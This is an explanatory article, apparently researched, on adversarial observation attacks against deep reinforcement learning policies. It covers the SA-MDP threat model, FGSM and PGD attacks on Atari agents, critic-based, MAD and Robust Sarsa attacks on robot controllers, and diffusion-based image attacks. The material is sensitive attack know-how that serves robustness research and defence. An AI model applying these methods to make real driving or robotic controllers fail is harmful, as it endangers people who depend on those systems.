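# Observation perturbation attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies

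## What is an observation attack on a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Engineers have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes the decisions, for video games, robot control, autonomous driving and energy management. An observation attack makes a trained agent fail by altering the data that reach its network, such as a camera image, a GPS position or a list of joint angles, without changing the environment itself. For example, if an attack shifts a car's reported position by a few metres, the agent may plan a route that hits a wall.

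The technique comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The best-known ones are photographs that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too faint for a person to notice. In 2017 Behzadan and Munir applied the idea to trained agents, followed the same year by Huang, Papernot and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The basic setting has changed little since. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) make much the same assumptions in attacking world models, which are networks that predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions.

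### The agent and its task

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation, until the episode ends. In a video game, the reward is the change in score. The agent in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) sees only the picture on the screen, not the internal state of the game emulator. An observation attack exploits this difference between the state of the world and the agent's observation of it by altering the observation.

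The policy, written π, is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Here it is always a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Many training methods also use a critic, a network that estimates the expected return of a state, V(s), or of an action in a state, Q(s, a). An attacker with access to a critic can use it to estimate which actions would lower the agent's return most.

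Five training algorithms recur in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) learns the value Q of every action and plays the action with the highest value, so it has no separate policy network. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016), trains a policy (the actor) alongside a critic, with many copies of the agent running in parallel. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) learns a policy that outputs probabilities, and limits how far those probabilities can move in one update. According to *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), this limit makes TRPO inefficient because it has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), gets a similar effect with less computation, because its training objective offers no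 further gain once an action's probability has moved outside a set band around its old value. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is for continuous actions. Its actor outputs one exact action, and its critic scores that action.

Most experiments use one of two families of tasks, one of which is Atari games. Each raw Atari frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The DQN pipeline converts it to grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84, then stacks the last four frames to capture motion. Huang and colleagues rescale the brightness values to between 0 and 1. The network takes in 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers and outputs one number for each legal joystick action. The games tested in 2013 had between 4 and 18 legal actions.

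MuJoCo is a physics simulator for moving bodies. Agents in its tasks usually observe a list of measurements, such as joint positions, joint velocities and contact forces, rather than images. They output a list of real numbers that drive the joints. These actions are not chosen from a fixed set, which affects how an attacker defines a wrong action.

### The attack step by step

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, wrote down the definition that later papers keep coming back to. They call the trained agent's situation a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. One time step runs as follows:

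1. The world is in its true state s.
2. The attacker replaces s with ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted substitutes.
3. The agent under attack, the victim, draws its action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), starting from the true s.

Step 4 separates this attack from most others. If the attacker shows the victim a ball two pixels too low, the real ball still continues from its true position. The attacker can affect the reward only through the victim's choice of action, as *WMAttack* (2026) explains for agents built on world models. A perturbation that leaves the action unchanged therefore has no effect on the rest of the episode, as Schott, Delas and colleagues note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). Policies with memory are a partial exception. If the attacker alters an Atari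 frame before the frames are stacked, the altered frame stays in the input for three more steps.

The set B(s) limits which states the attacker can substitute for s. Without a limit, the attacker could hide the true state from the agent completely, which would make the problem trivial. Zhang and colleagues intend B(s) to contain states close to s, such as those within a sensor's known error.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the POMDP, the standard model of partial observation, cannot describe the situation, because it assigns fixed probabilities to observations, whereas an adversary picks the worst one. Schott and colleagues nevertheless write the attack as a POMDP with an altered observation function. The two positions are compatible, because a victim facing one fixed attacker does face an ordinary POMDP with misleading sensors. The difficulty Zhang and colleagues describe arises when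 the attacker can adapt to whatever policy the victim adopts.

### How large a change the attacker may make

In practice, researchers define B(s) as the set of observations whose distance from the true one is at most a budget ε. They measure this distance with a norm, which reduces 28,224 separate changes to one number. Three norms are common, and they permit very different edits. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

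Huang and colleagues put the three on a common scale by asking how large each norm would be if every number changed by exactly ε. For an input of d numbers that gives a limit of ε for l∞, ε√d for l2 and εd for l1. An ordinary 8-bit screen has 256 levels of grey, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. With ε set to one grey level and d = 28,224, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Norm | Limit | One way to use up the whole budget |
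|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.0039 | shift every number by one grey level |
| l2 | 0.66 | shift a single number by 168 grey levels |
| l1 | 110.7 | turn about 110 numbers from black to white |

The uniform shift in the first row fits within all three limits. Every change that the l∞ budget permits is also within the l2 budget, and every change within the l2 budget is within the l1 budget. An l1 attacker therefore has strictly more options than an l2 or l∞ attacker at the "same" ε, so comparing norms at equal ε favours the l1 attacker.

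The norm also determines whether the victim could still work out the true state. Rathbun and colleagues separate superficial changes, which leave the information about the true state intact, from changes that show the agent a false state. Shifting a Pong screen by one grey level is superficial, because the ball is still visible. An l1 budget is large enough to draw in new objects, and in one example from Huang and colleagues the perturbation adds a fake second ball below the real one. In Rathbun and colleagues' formal treatment, a perturbation is guaranteed to stay superficial if ε is at most half the smallest distance between two genuine observations.

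That guarantee means little for a MuJoCo robot, because its inputs are continuous measurements and a slightly wrong joint angle looks exactly like the correct angle for a slightly different pose. The budgets are also hard to compare between tasks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets its ε in the raw units of each coordinate, so the same value means different things for different robots.

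Restricting attacks to perturbations with a small norm is a convention inherited from image classification, and not all researchers follow it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some recent defences reduce the effect of norm-bounded attacks even when the bound ε is large.

### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's abilities and goals. Results from papers with different threat models are not comparable. Nearly all papers assume that the victim's weights stay fixed during the attack, but their other assumptions vary. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) defend the fixed-weights assumption as realistic in *Adversarial Policies*, because operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

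1. What does the attacker know? A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights. It can therefore compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which tells it the direction in which to push each number. A black-box attacker lacks this, but the term covers a wide range. Some black-box attackers can query the victim and read off its action probabilities, others get only the chosen action. Huang and colleagues test attackers who know the training algorithm but not the random starting weights, and attackers who do not know the algorithm either. At the far end, the 2026 work on robotic controllers assumes nothing beyond recordings of the task done safely, possibly by some other agent.

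2. Where does it sit? The usual answer is somewhere between the sensor and the network. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) gives the cases of measurement error, sensor noise and a man in the middle who rewrites the signal in transit. In a team of agents, the attacker may control the inputs of only a few members, as in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

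3. How often does it act? Many papers perturb every observation. Others ration the attacker to a fraction of the time steps, the attack rate. Speed matters too if the attack has to run live. Schott and colleagues put the cost of FGSM (the fast gradient sign method, a single step along the sign of the gradient) at one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD (projected gradient descent, several small steps that each stay within the budget) takes tens to hundreds of passes, and black-box search takes hundreds to thousands of queries for a single observation.

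4. What does it want? An untargeted attacker wants the victim to do badly in any way at all, either by departing from its usual action at each step or by collecting a low return over the episode. A targeted attacker has a particular action, state or behaviour in mind, for instance a crash.

Gleave and colleagues object to the second item because attackers usually cannot modify an agent's observations directly. Pedestrians can change what a car's camera records by walking in front of it, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or delete a building. The objection is fair when white-box results are used to predict real attacks, but weaker when they are used to audit a controller. The 2026 analysis of multi-agent systems justifies its white-box attacker by arguing that weaker tests may miss real vulnerabilities, and a designer auditing a controller already has its weights.

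Several related attacks fall outside this definition. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the rewards or the environment during training so that the agent learns the wrong policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey many such methods in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An action attack changes the agent's command after the agent has chosen it, without altering the observation, so a car that chose one steering angle turns by another. In the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the attacker controls an opponent in the same environment as the victim. The opponent is a simulated humanoid robot that can alter the victim's observations only by moving its own body.

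### What differs from attacking a classifier

Someone who attacks an image classifier normally knows the correct label and pushes the model away from it. A policy has no such label, because nobody has marked the correct move for every frame of a game. Huang and colleagues instead treat the action the victim policy ranks highest as correct and push the policy away from that. This assumes that the victim plays well. If it was about to choose a bad action, the same perturbation may lead it to a better one.

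The inputs also arrive in sequence, and neighbouring ones are nearly alike, which can save the attacker work. Schott and colleagues describe a black-box method that searches for a perturbation with a genetic algorithm. It starts each search from the best solutions for the previous frame, so it converges faster.

Unlike a classifier, an agent influences its next input through its actions. One wrong action can put it in a state it would otherwise never have visited, perhaps one that its training never covered. Wu and colleagues point out that the damage may therefore take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate. An attacker may even do best by inducing an action that does no immediate harm but leads to a bad state later.

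Counting the agent's wrong actions is a poor measure of an attack's success. The usual measure is lost return, which is the return without the attack (the natural return) minus the return under it (the attacked return). Huang and colleagues, for example, average the undiscounted return over ten runs. In Pong, a wrong paddle movement may have no effect on the score while the ball is at the far side of the screen, but the same movement just before the ball arrives loses a point. An attack that changes most of the victim's actions can therefore do less harm than one that changes a few at the right moments, so a classifier's error rate cannot be converted into an agent's lost return, or the reverse.

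## How does a tiny change in pixels make a game-playing policy choose badly?

An Atari policy takes in 28,224 numbers at every step, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Each change may be far too small to matter alone, but the changes add up if they all push the output in the same direction. FGSM, the one-step attack that Huang and colleagues brought over from image classification in 2017, uses little computation to find whether to raise or lower each number.

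### How small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest for a linear score. Let g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d be the margin by which a policy prefers "up" to "down", where x holds the d inputs and w holds their weights. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker lowers g the most by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative weight. Each term then falls by ε|wᵢ|, and no term cancels another.

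If d = 28,224, every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 0.001 (about a quarter of one grey level), the score moves by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.28. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.0017. The deliberate pattern therefore shifts the score 168 times as much as the random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount. If "up" led by a margin of 0.1, the deliberate pattern would reverse the policy's choice, but the random pattern's typical shift would be far too small to do so.

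The factor of 168 is the best case for the attacker and occurs only when the weights are equal in size. With uneven weights the advantage is smaller, but it still tends to grow with the number of inputs, so images, which have many pixels, are convenient targets.

FGSM treats the policy network as linear near the current frame, although real networks are nonlinear, and uses the gradient in place of the weights. Huang and colleagues justify this approximation by arguing that deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces. A small change to the frame will then often stay within one piece, where the linear approximation is exact.

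### A loss without a label

The gradient has to be the gradient of something. Since no frame comes with a correct label, the policy's own favourite action, a*, takes its place. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*, which simplifies to

J(x) = −log π(a* | x)

J is close to zero when the policy is nearly certain of a* and grows as that probability falls. The attacker runs the frame through the network, notes a*, computes J and propagates the gradient back to the pixels, with the network's weights held fixed. The attacked frame is

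x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a policy's confidence does not protect it. A confident policy's gradient may be tiny, but FGSM still moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε.

It helps to write the gradient out. If z_a is the network's raw score for action a, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, then

∇ₓJ = Σ π(a | x) · (∇ₓz_a − ∇ₓz_a*), summed over all actions a other than a*

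FGSM weights each alternative action in proportion to its current probability, so it mostly promotes the second most probable action. The formula doesn't include the return, and this action may be almost as good as a*, or may even be the same move. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked the six legal actions in Pong by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. An attack that swaps one "up" action for the other therefore succeeds as measured by J but has no effect on the game.

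DQN needs an extra step. Always playing the action with the highest Q-value amounts to a policy that gives a* a probability of exactly 1. A slight change to the pixels leaves that 1 where it was, so the gradient of J is zero for almost every input and FGSM has no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore pass the Q-values through a softmax:

π(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19. A small fall in the highest Q-value now raises J, so the gradient is useful again. The softmax is used only in the attacker's calculation, and the victim still picks the action with the highest Q-value during play.

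### What each budget looks like on screen

The sign rule is the best linear attack under an l∞ budget. The other two norms have their own best attacks, and Huang and colleagues derive all three from the same gradient. In the linear example they tie: with every weight at 0.01, each version moves the score by 0.28. They separate once some pixels matter more than others. Suppose that 282 of the inputs have weights of 0.1 and the rest have weights of 0.001, with ε still at 0.001 and every pixel free to move in the harmful direction:

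| Norm | FGSM change | On the screen | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | ε · sign(∇J) | a faint, even grain over the whole picture | 0.056 |
| l2 | ε√d · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂ | a grain that is strongest where the network is most sensitive | 0.28 |
| l1 | spend a total of εd on the inputs with the largest gradients | about 28 numbers jump between black and white, the rest stay as they were | 2.8 |

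In Pong, the pixels that matter most are around the ball. Huang and colleagues attack a DQN agent that is about to return the ball. Under the l∞ budget, the attacked image looks identical to the original, but the agent misses the ball and loses the point. Under the l1 budget, the best perturbation adds a false second ball, and the agent also misses.

A person shown two balls might also follow the wrong one, so the l1 failure is partly due to the image itself. The l∞ failure can't be explained this way, because a person would see nothing wrong with the image.

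### The 2017 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on policies trained with A3C, TRPO and DQN to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best, though only one for A3C on Seaquest. They averaged each return over ten runs.

Relatively small perturbations significantly reduced every policy's return. In many cases, an l∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. The l1 attack did the most damage at equal ε, as expected from the uneven example above. Perturbations computed on one network also reduced the returns of separately trained networks, though by less.

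DQN was the most vulnerable of the three algorithms, especially to l∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All three used the same network architecture, two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units, so the architecture cannot explain the difference. One plausible cause is that DQN always plays the action with the highest Q-value, so its choice changes as soon as a different action ranks first, whereas A3C and TRPO draw actions from probabilities that shift gradually. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used at most three policies per pairing of algorithm and game, so the ranking may not hold beyond those networks.

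With a budget of ε = 0.001, a pixel that starts on an exact grey level moves by only about a quarter of a level, so rounding to 8 bits returns it to its original value. Huang and colleagues mention this as evidence that the change is invisible, but it also means that the attack disappears if anything rounds the image afterwards, as a camera, a video link or an ordinary image file would. The attacker must therefore alter the image after the last such rounding, inside the software that passes floating-point numbers to the network. Someone with that much access could probably overwrite the agent's action directly, so the results at 0.001 are good evidence of how sensitive these networks are but not of what an outsider could do. Later work mostly sets ε to at least 1/255, a whole grey level, which survives rounding.

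### Random noise and the map of actions

An adversarial perturbation can ruin a policy's play even when random noise of the same size has little effect. Kos and Song tested random noise on an A3C agent that played Pong from single frames of 42 by 42 pixels. They added noise to every frame, drawn uniformly between 0 and a limit β. The agent played about as well as before with β up to 0.02, but its play collapsed at β = 0.05 and above. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels in their tests, which used ε values of 0.001 and 0.005.

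Kos and Song describe the gap as "an order of magnitude" in their introduction and "orders of magnitude" in their results. The linear model gives a similar figure, since a frame contains 1,764 numbers and the square root of 1,764 is 42. The experiment may understate the gap because its noise, which lies between 0 and β, is never negative. The noise therefore brightens the whole picture by β/2 on average, and this brightening does not cancel out as noise centred on zero would.

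They also drew maps of what the policy does near a single frame. One axis runs in the FGSM direction and the other in a random perpendicular direction. At each point they built the corresponding image, sampled the policy's action seven times and coloured the point by the most common result. The maps show fragments with different actions close together, whereas a robust policy would give one broad patch of colour around the original frame. The fragments remained when they merged duplicate actions. Retraining the agent on noisy or attacked frames seemed, if anything, to break the regions up further.

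The maps fit the attack results, but they cover only one frame and one flat slice through a space of 1,764 dimensions. The sampling also adds speckle. If a policy gives two actions probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely action wins a majority vote of seven samples about 39% of the time. Some of the fragments may therefore be places where the policy was nearly indifferent, rather than places where a small change in the picture reversed a firm preference.

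### Several small steps instead of one

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original frame, and relies on it for the whole step. If the step leaves the linear piece it started in, the gradient on the far side may point elsewhere. PGD takes K smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient after each. Zhang and colleagues write the version for DQN as

x_{k+1} = x_k + (ε/K) · sign(∇J(x_k)), for k = 0, …, K − 1

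The label stays fixed at a*, the action the network chose for the unperturbed frame. With K = 10 and ε = 1/255, each step moves a pixel by a tenth of a grey level, so ten steps always stay within the budget. Versions with larger steps have to clip the result back into it.

An example with one pixel shows the benefit of taking several small steps. Suppose that as the pixel gets brighter, J rises at a rate of one unit per full budget until the change reaches 35% of the budget, then falls at the same rate. FGSM uses only the upward slope at the start, so it brightens the pixel by the full budget, overshoots the peak, and leaves J 0.30 units lower than before. Ten-step PGD climbs to the peak, moves back and forth across it, and leaves J 0.30 units higher than before.

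More steps usually make an attack on J stronger, but they do not guarantee a lower return. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked a DQN agent in LunarLander, a landing task with eight input numbers, at budgets of up to 0.05. Averaged over the budgets, the agent kept 79% of its normal score under FGSM and 85% under ten-step PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step was enough to cross the sensitive decision boundaries. The step size may also have contributed. With steps of ε/K, any input whose gradient changes sign along the way moves by less than the full budget, while FGSM always uses all of it. On a highway driving task with 25 inputs, the attacks lowered a DQN agent's score by only about 3% (FGSM) and 1% (PGD).

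The step size is therefore worth tuning. APGD, an automatic variant of PGD, halves its step size during the attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) compares APGD with PGD at a fixed step size of 0.01 on Q-networks. It suggests that APGD's finer steps reach the intended wrong action with less distortion and so can lower the return further.

Even a perfect optimiser of J would be short-sighted, because J only concerns dislodging the policy's preferred action at the current step. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise gradient attacks in general for ignoring what happens to the agent later.

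### Undefended DQN at one grey level

The short-sighted attack is enough to make an ordinary DQN play badly. Zhang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD with an l∞ budget of 1/255 on every frame and averaged the returns over 50 episodes. In Pong, the agent's score fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road and scores for each crossing, it fell from 34 to 0. In BankHeist, it fell from 1,308 to 56.

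They also tried to prove, decision by decision, that no perturbation within the budget could change the agent's action. They could not certify any of the undefended agents' decisions in these three games. The failed proofs do not show that an attack exists for every frame, but together with the scores they make it unlikely that the agents are much more robust than they appear.

These numbers have limited generality because Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames, where most DQN papers use 20 million, and did not stack frames, so each decision depended on a single attacked picture. Newer experiments still show the collapse. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a standard DQN at the same budget drops from 33.9 to 0 in one Atari game and from 41,492 to 0 in another, under both PGD and MinBest, an attack that lowers the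 score of the best action. Because both attacks reduce the game score to 0, tests on undefended DQN can no longer distinguish a strong attack from a very strong one, and most recent papers compare attacks on defended agents instead.

### Newer attacks and newer agents

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues against using norm budgets at all, because bounded noise rarely changes what an image means. In a simulated driving scene attacked by PGD at 15/255, the noise is plainly visible, but the pedestrians are still in the same places. The paper's alternative attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on ordinary play. It generates a plausible next frame and steers it towards images that make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. For instance, it can produce the same street without the pedestrians.

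When it attacks every frame, SHIFT lowers an undefended DQN's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34.1 to 1.2 in Freeway, from 75.4 to −354 in the shooting game Doom, and from 40.3 to 9.8 in the AirSim driving simulator. In 2020, PGD lowered the Atari scores at least as much while changing each pixel by at most one grey level. An attack on an undefended DQN therefore does not need to change what the picture means. The argument against norm budgets applies mainly to defended agents, some of which remove the noise before acting.

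Other recent work attacks agents built on world models instead of DQN. DreamerV3, the usual target, compresses each image into an internal state that it carries from step to step, and its actor and critic both use that state. *ARB4WM* (2026) explains that a perturbed frame can therefore corrupt the agent's memory, value estimates and imagined futures as well as its current action. A recurrent memory also has no fixed point at which an altered frame drops out, unlike a stack of four frames.

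The effect of an attack depends on the model's architecture. Rathbun and colleagues attacked four visual world models and could make all of them misjudge the current state, but they could distort the predicted dynamics, meaning how the state would change next, in only three. The exception, r2Dreamer, has a dynamics predictor that takes no direct input from the image, so the perturbation barely reaches it. These results do not include how much return an agent would lose.

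*CIVA* (2026) sets stricter rules for attacks on DreamerV3 in Pong, the open-ended game Crafter and a walking task. The attacker may use only current and past frames and must deliver each perturbation before the next step of the game. Each colour image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains 12,288 numbers, so under the linear argument a deliberate pattern can still have up to 111 times the effect of random signs.

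*WMAttack*, which searches automatically for the best attack on each Atari game, gives the broadest recent figures for lost returns. In ten of the fifteen games from Alien to Hero in its alphabetical list, the best attack is APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a direct descendant of the 2017 method. The paper measures damage as "Drop", apparently the share of the return that the agent loses, and reports 0.974 for BankHeist, 0.973 for Boxing and 0.879 for Breakout. On Freeway, "Flip", which appears to be the share of actions changed, is 0.524, but Drop is 0.000. Either the changed actions did no harm or the agent had no points to lose, since an agent that never crosses the road would also have a Drop of zero.

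## How are policies with continuous actions attacked?

A robot controller usually has far fewer inputs than an Atari policy. The agent for Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs, observes 17 numbers, and the agent for Humanoid observes 376. In the linear model, a deliberate pattern on Walker2d therefore moves the output at most √17 (about 4) times as much as random signs do, compared with 168 times on an Atari screen. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, noted that all earlier attacks targeted agents with image inputs, and set out to attack agents that observe only a few measurements.

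A policy with continuous actions outputs real numbers, and almost any change to the observation alters them slightly, so a changed action alone doesn't count as a successful attack. Sending a robot's joint 0.32 instead of 0.31 will probably do no harm, and a larger change might even help the robot walk. The attacker needs another definition of a bad action, which could be one that the agent's own critic scores poorly, one far from the original action, or one that scores poorly under a critic the attacker has trained.

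### Following the agent's critic

Pattanaik and colleagues define the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q-value. DDPG's critic estimates Q, so an attacker who has both the actor and the critic can search for a false observation that leads the actor to a low-value action:

1. Compute the gradient of the critic's value with respect to the observation, and scale it to length 1.
2. Draw several random step lengths, and move the observation against the gradient by each of them.
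3. Run the actor on each candidate observation to get an action.
4. Score each action with the critic at the true state, and keep the candidate with the lowest score.

A simpler version adds random noise instead of following the gradient, then keeps the worst sample. On cart-pole and Mountain Car, both versions lowered the return more than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues, and the gradient version did best. These tasks have discrete actions and only 4 and 2 inputs, so few that random search can cover much of the permitted region. Pattanaik and colleagues used DDPG to train more robust robots, but did not publish the same comparison of attacks for it.

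Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in step 1. The original method differentiates Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), where ŝ is the false observation, so the gradient has two parts:

∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

The first part of the gradient, which comes from the critic's state input, measures how the value would change if the robot were really in a different state. An observation attack doesn't move the robot, so this part is irrelevant. The corrected attack keeps the critic's state input at the true state s and differentiates Q(s, π(ŝ)) with respect to the perturbed observation ŝ. This leaves only the second part, which measures how the perturbation changes the value through the policy's action.

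The extra term can reverse the attack. Suppose the observation is a robot's forward lean, and the critic's value falls by 3 for each degree of real lean. Suppose also that showing the actor one extra degree changes its action so that the value in the true state rises by 1. The original gradient is −3 + 1 = −2, so the attacker exaggerates the lean and improves the robot's actions. Step 4 would then reject every candidate. The corrected gradient is +1, so the attacker understates the lean and the value falls.

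Like PGD, the corrected attack takes K small steps within the budget. For an l∞ budget, each step is

s_{k+1} = s_k − η · sign(∇Q(s₀, π(s_k))), for k = 0, …, K − 1

where s₀ is the true observation and η is the step size. Zhang and colleagues found this form more successful than the original.

The attack still depends on the critic. If the critic is inaccurate after training, or if its output varies sharply with small changes in its input, its gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. A failed attack may then be due to a bad critic rather than a robust policy.

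PPO poses a further problem because its critic estimates only V(s) and doesn't score individual actions. Zhang and colleagues tried searching instead for the observation with the lowest V. This finds observations of bad states, such as a robot in the middle of a fall, but the policy's response to such an observation may be harmless. A robot standing firmly might make a recovery movement and carry on. On Walker2d, this attack lowered the average return only slightly, from 4,620 to 4,589.

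### Pushing the action away from the original

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, also from Zhang and colleagues, doesn't use a critic. PPO draws its action from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean π(s) and covariance Σ, which describes how widely the actions vary. MAD looks for the observation that moves this distribution the furthest, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Σ is the same in every state, this means maximising

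(π(s) − π(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(ŝ))

When the joints vary independently, the formula divides each joint's squared change by that joint's variance. A shift of 0.2 in a joint whose standard deviation is 0.1 counts as 4, while a shift of 0.3 in a joint whose standard deviation is 0.5 counts as 0.36. DDPG outputs a single action with no variance, so the attacker sets Σ to the identity matrix and maximises the ordinary squared distance.

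Plain gradient ascent can't start from the true observation, because the action difference there is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero. MAD therefore adds random noise to the gradient at each step, which moves the search off the starting point. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

Zhang and colleagues base MAD on a theorem about the most that an attack can cost. The loss in value is at most α times the largest total variation distance between the action distributions with and without the attack, where total variation runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and

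α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

with R_max the largest possible reward in absolute size. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 R_max. Discounted returns can only lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no attack can cost more than 200 R_max, and the theorem is informative only when the distance is below about 1%. It also works in one direction only. Nearly unchanged actions guarantee limited damage, but a large change in the action doesn't guarantee any damage at all.

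Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, call MAD the "opposite attack" and the critic method the "Q-function attack". They point out that both can run on recorded observations, without a robot acting on the results. A designer can therefore generate attacked data without making a real robot fall over.

### Training a critic for the attack

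The Robust Sarsa attack combines a critic's information about consequences with MAD's independence from the victim's training. Zhang and colleagues let the fixed victim act and record five things at each step: the state, action, reward, next state and next action. The initials spell Sarsa, the name of an older learning algorithm that uses the same data. They then train a new critic Q to minimise

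Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the reward received plus the estimate for the next step. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises sharp changes in the critic's value between the action taken, a, and any nearby action â. "Nearby" can mean within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1. The attacker then uses the new critic in the corrected critic attack.

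The penalty matters because the attacker follows the critic's slope. A jagged critic can predict returns fairly well on average and still have local slopes that come from fitting errors rather than the real effects of an action. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, undefended PPO kept a return of 2,757 under the attack without the penalty and 779 with it. On Walker2d, adding the penalty lowered the return under attack from 2,225 to 914. For an undefended DDPG agent balancing a pole, the attack without the penalty had no effect on the score of 1,000, while adding the penalty cut the score to 92. On Humanoid, the penalty made the attack weaker, raising the return from 716 to 1,036.

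Robust Sarsa is still a white-box attack because it needs the policy's weights to compute ∂π/∂s. It also needs a record of the victim's actions and rewards, but not the critic from training.

### How the attacks compare on undefended PPO

Zhang and colleagues attacked one undefended PPO agent on each of three tasks. The budgets are l∞ limits on changes to the normalised observations, and each return is the mean over 50 episodes with its standard deviation.

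| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Humanoid (ε = 0.075) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 ± 542 | 4,620 ± 38 | 5,271 ± 1,074 |
| Random noise | 2,915 ± 678 | 4,480 ± 465 | 5,648 ± 87 |
| Lowest V | 1,799 ± 935 | 4,589 ± 12 | 5,495 ± 119 |
| MAD | 1,505 ± 382 | 4,469 ± 716 | 1,140 ± 535 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 ± 33 | 914 ± 54 | 1,036 ± 420 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 ± 45 | 927 ± 66 | 884 ± 356 |

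The Walker2d agent kept about 97% or more of its return under each of the first three attacks, but only 20% under Robust Sarsa at the same budget. Testing it with only the first three attacks would have made it look almost immune. All three agents would have looked safe if tested with random noise alone. Humanoid scored higher with noise than without, but its unattacked episodes varied so much that this is weak evidence of a real improvement.

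On Hopper, the standard deviation of one trained agent's return across episodes was 542 without an attack but only 33 under Robust Sarsa, so the attack made the robot fail in nearly every episode. PPO can produce quite different agents from the same settings, so Zhang and colleagues also trained and attacked at least 15 agents per task.

None of these attacks finds the worst case. The unsmoothed Sarsa attack reduced the return on Humanoid to 716, which is lower than any result in the table, including that of the combined attack. Each figure is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and adversaries trained by reinforcement learning later lowered returns further.

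### Agents with safety limits

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent must obey safety rules as well as earn rewards. The environment assigns a cost whenever the agent breaks a rule, and the agent learns to maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit κ. Lost reward is then a poor measure of an attack's harm, because an attack that makes a car stop in an empty car park may eliminate its reward without endangering anyone.

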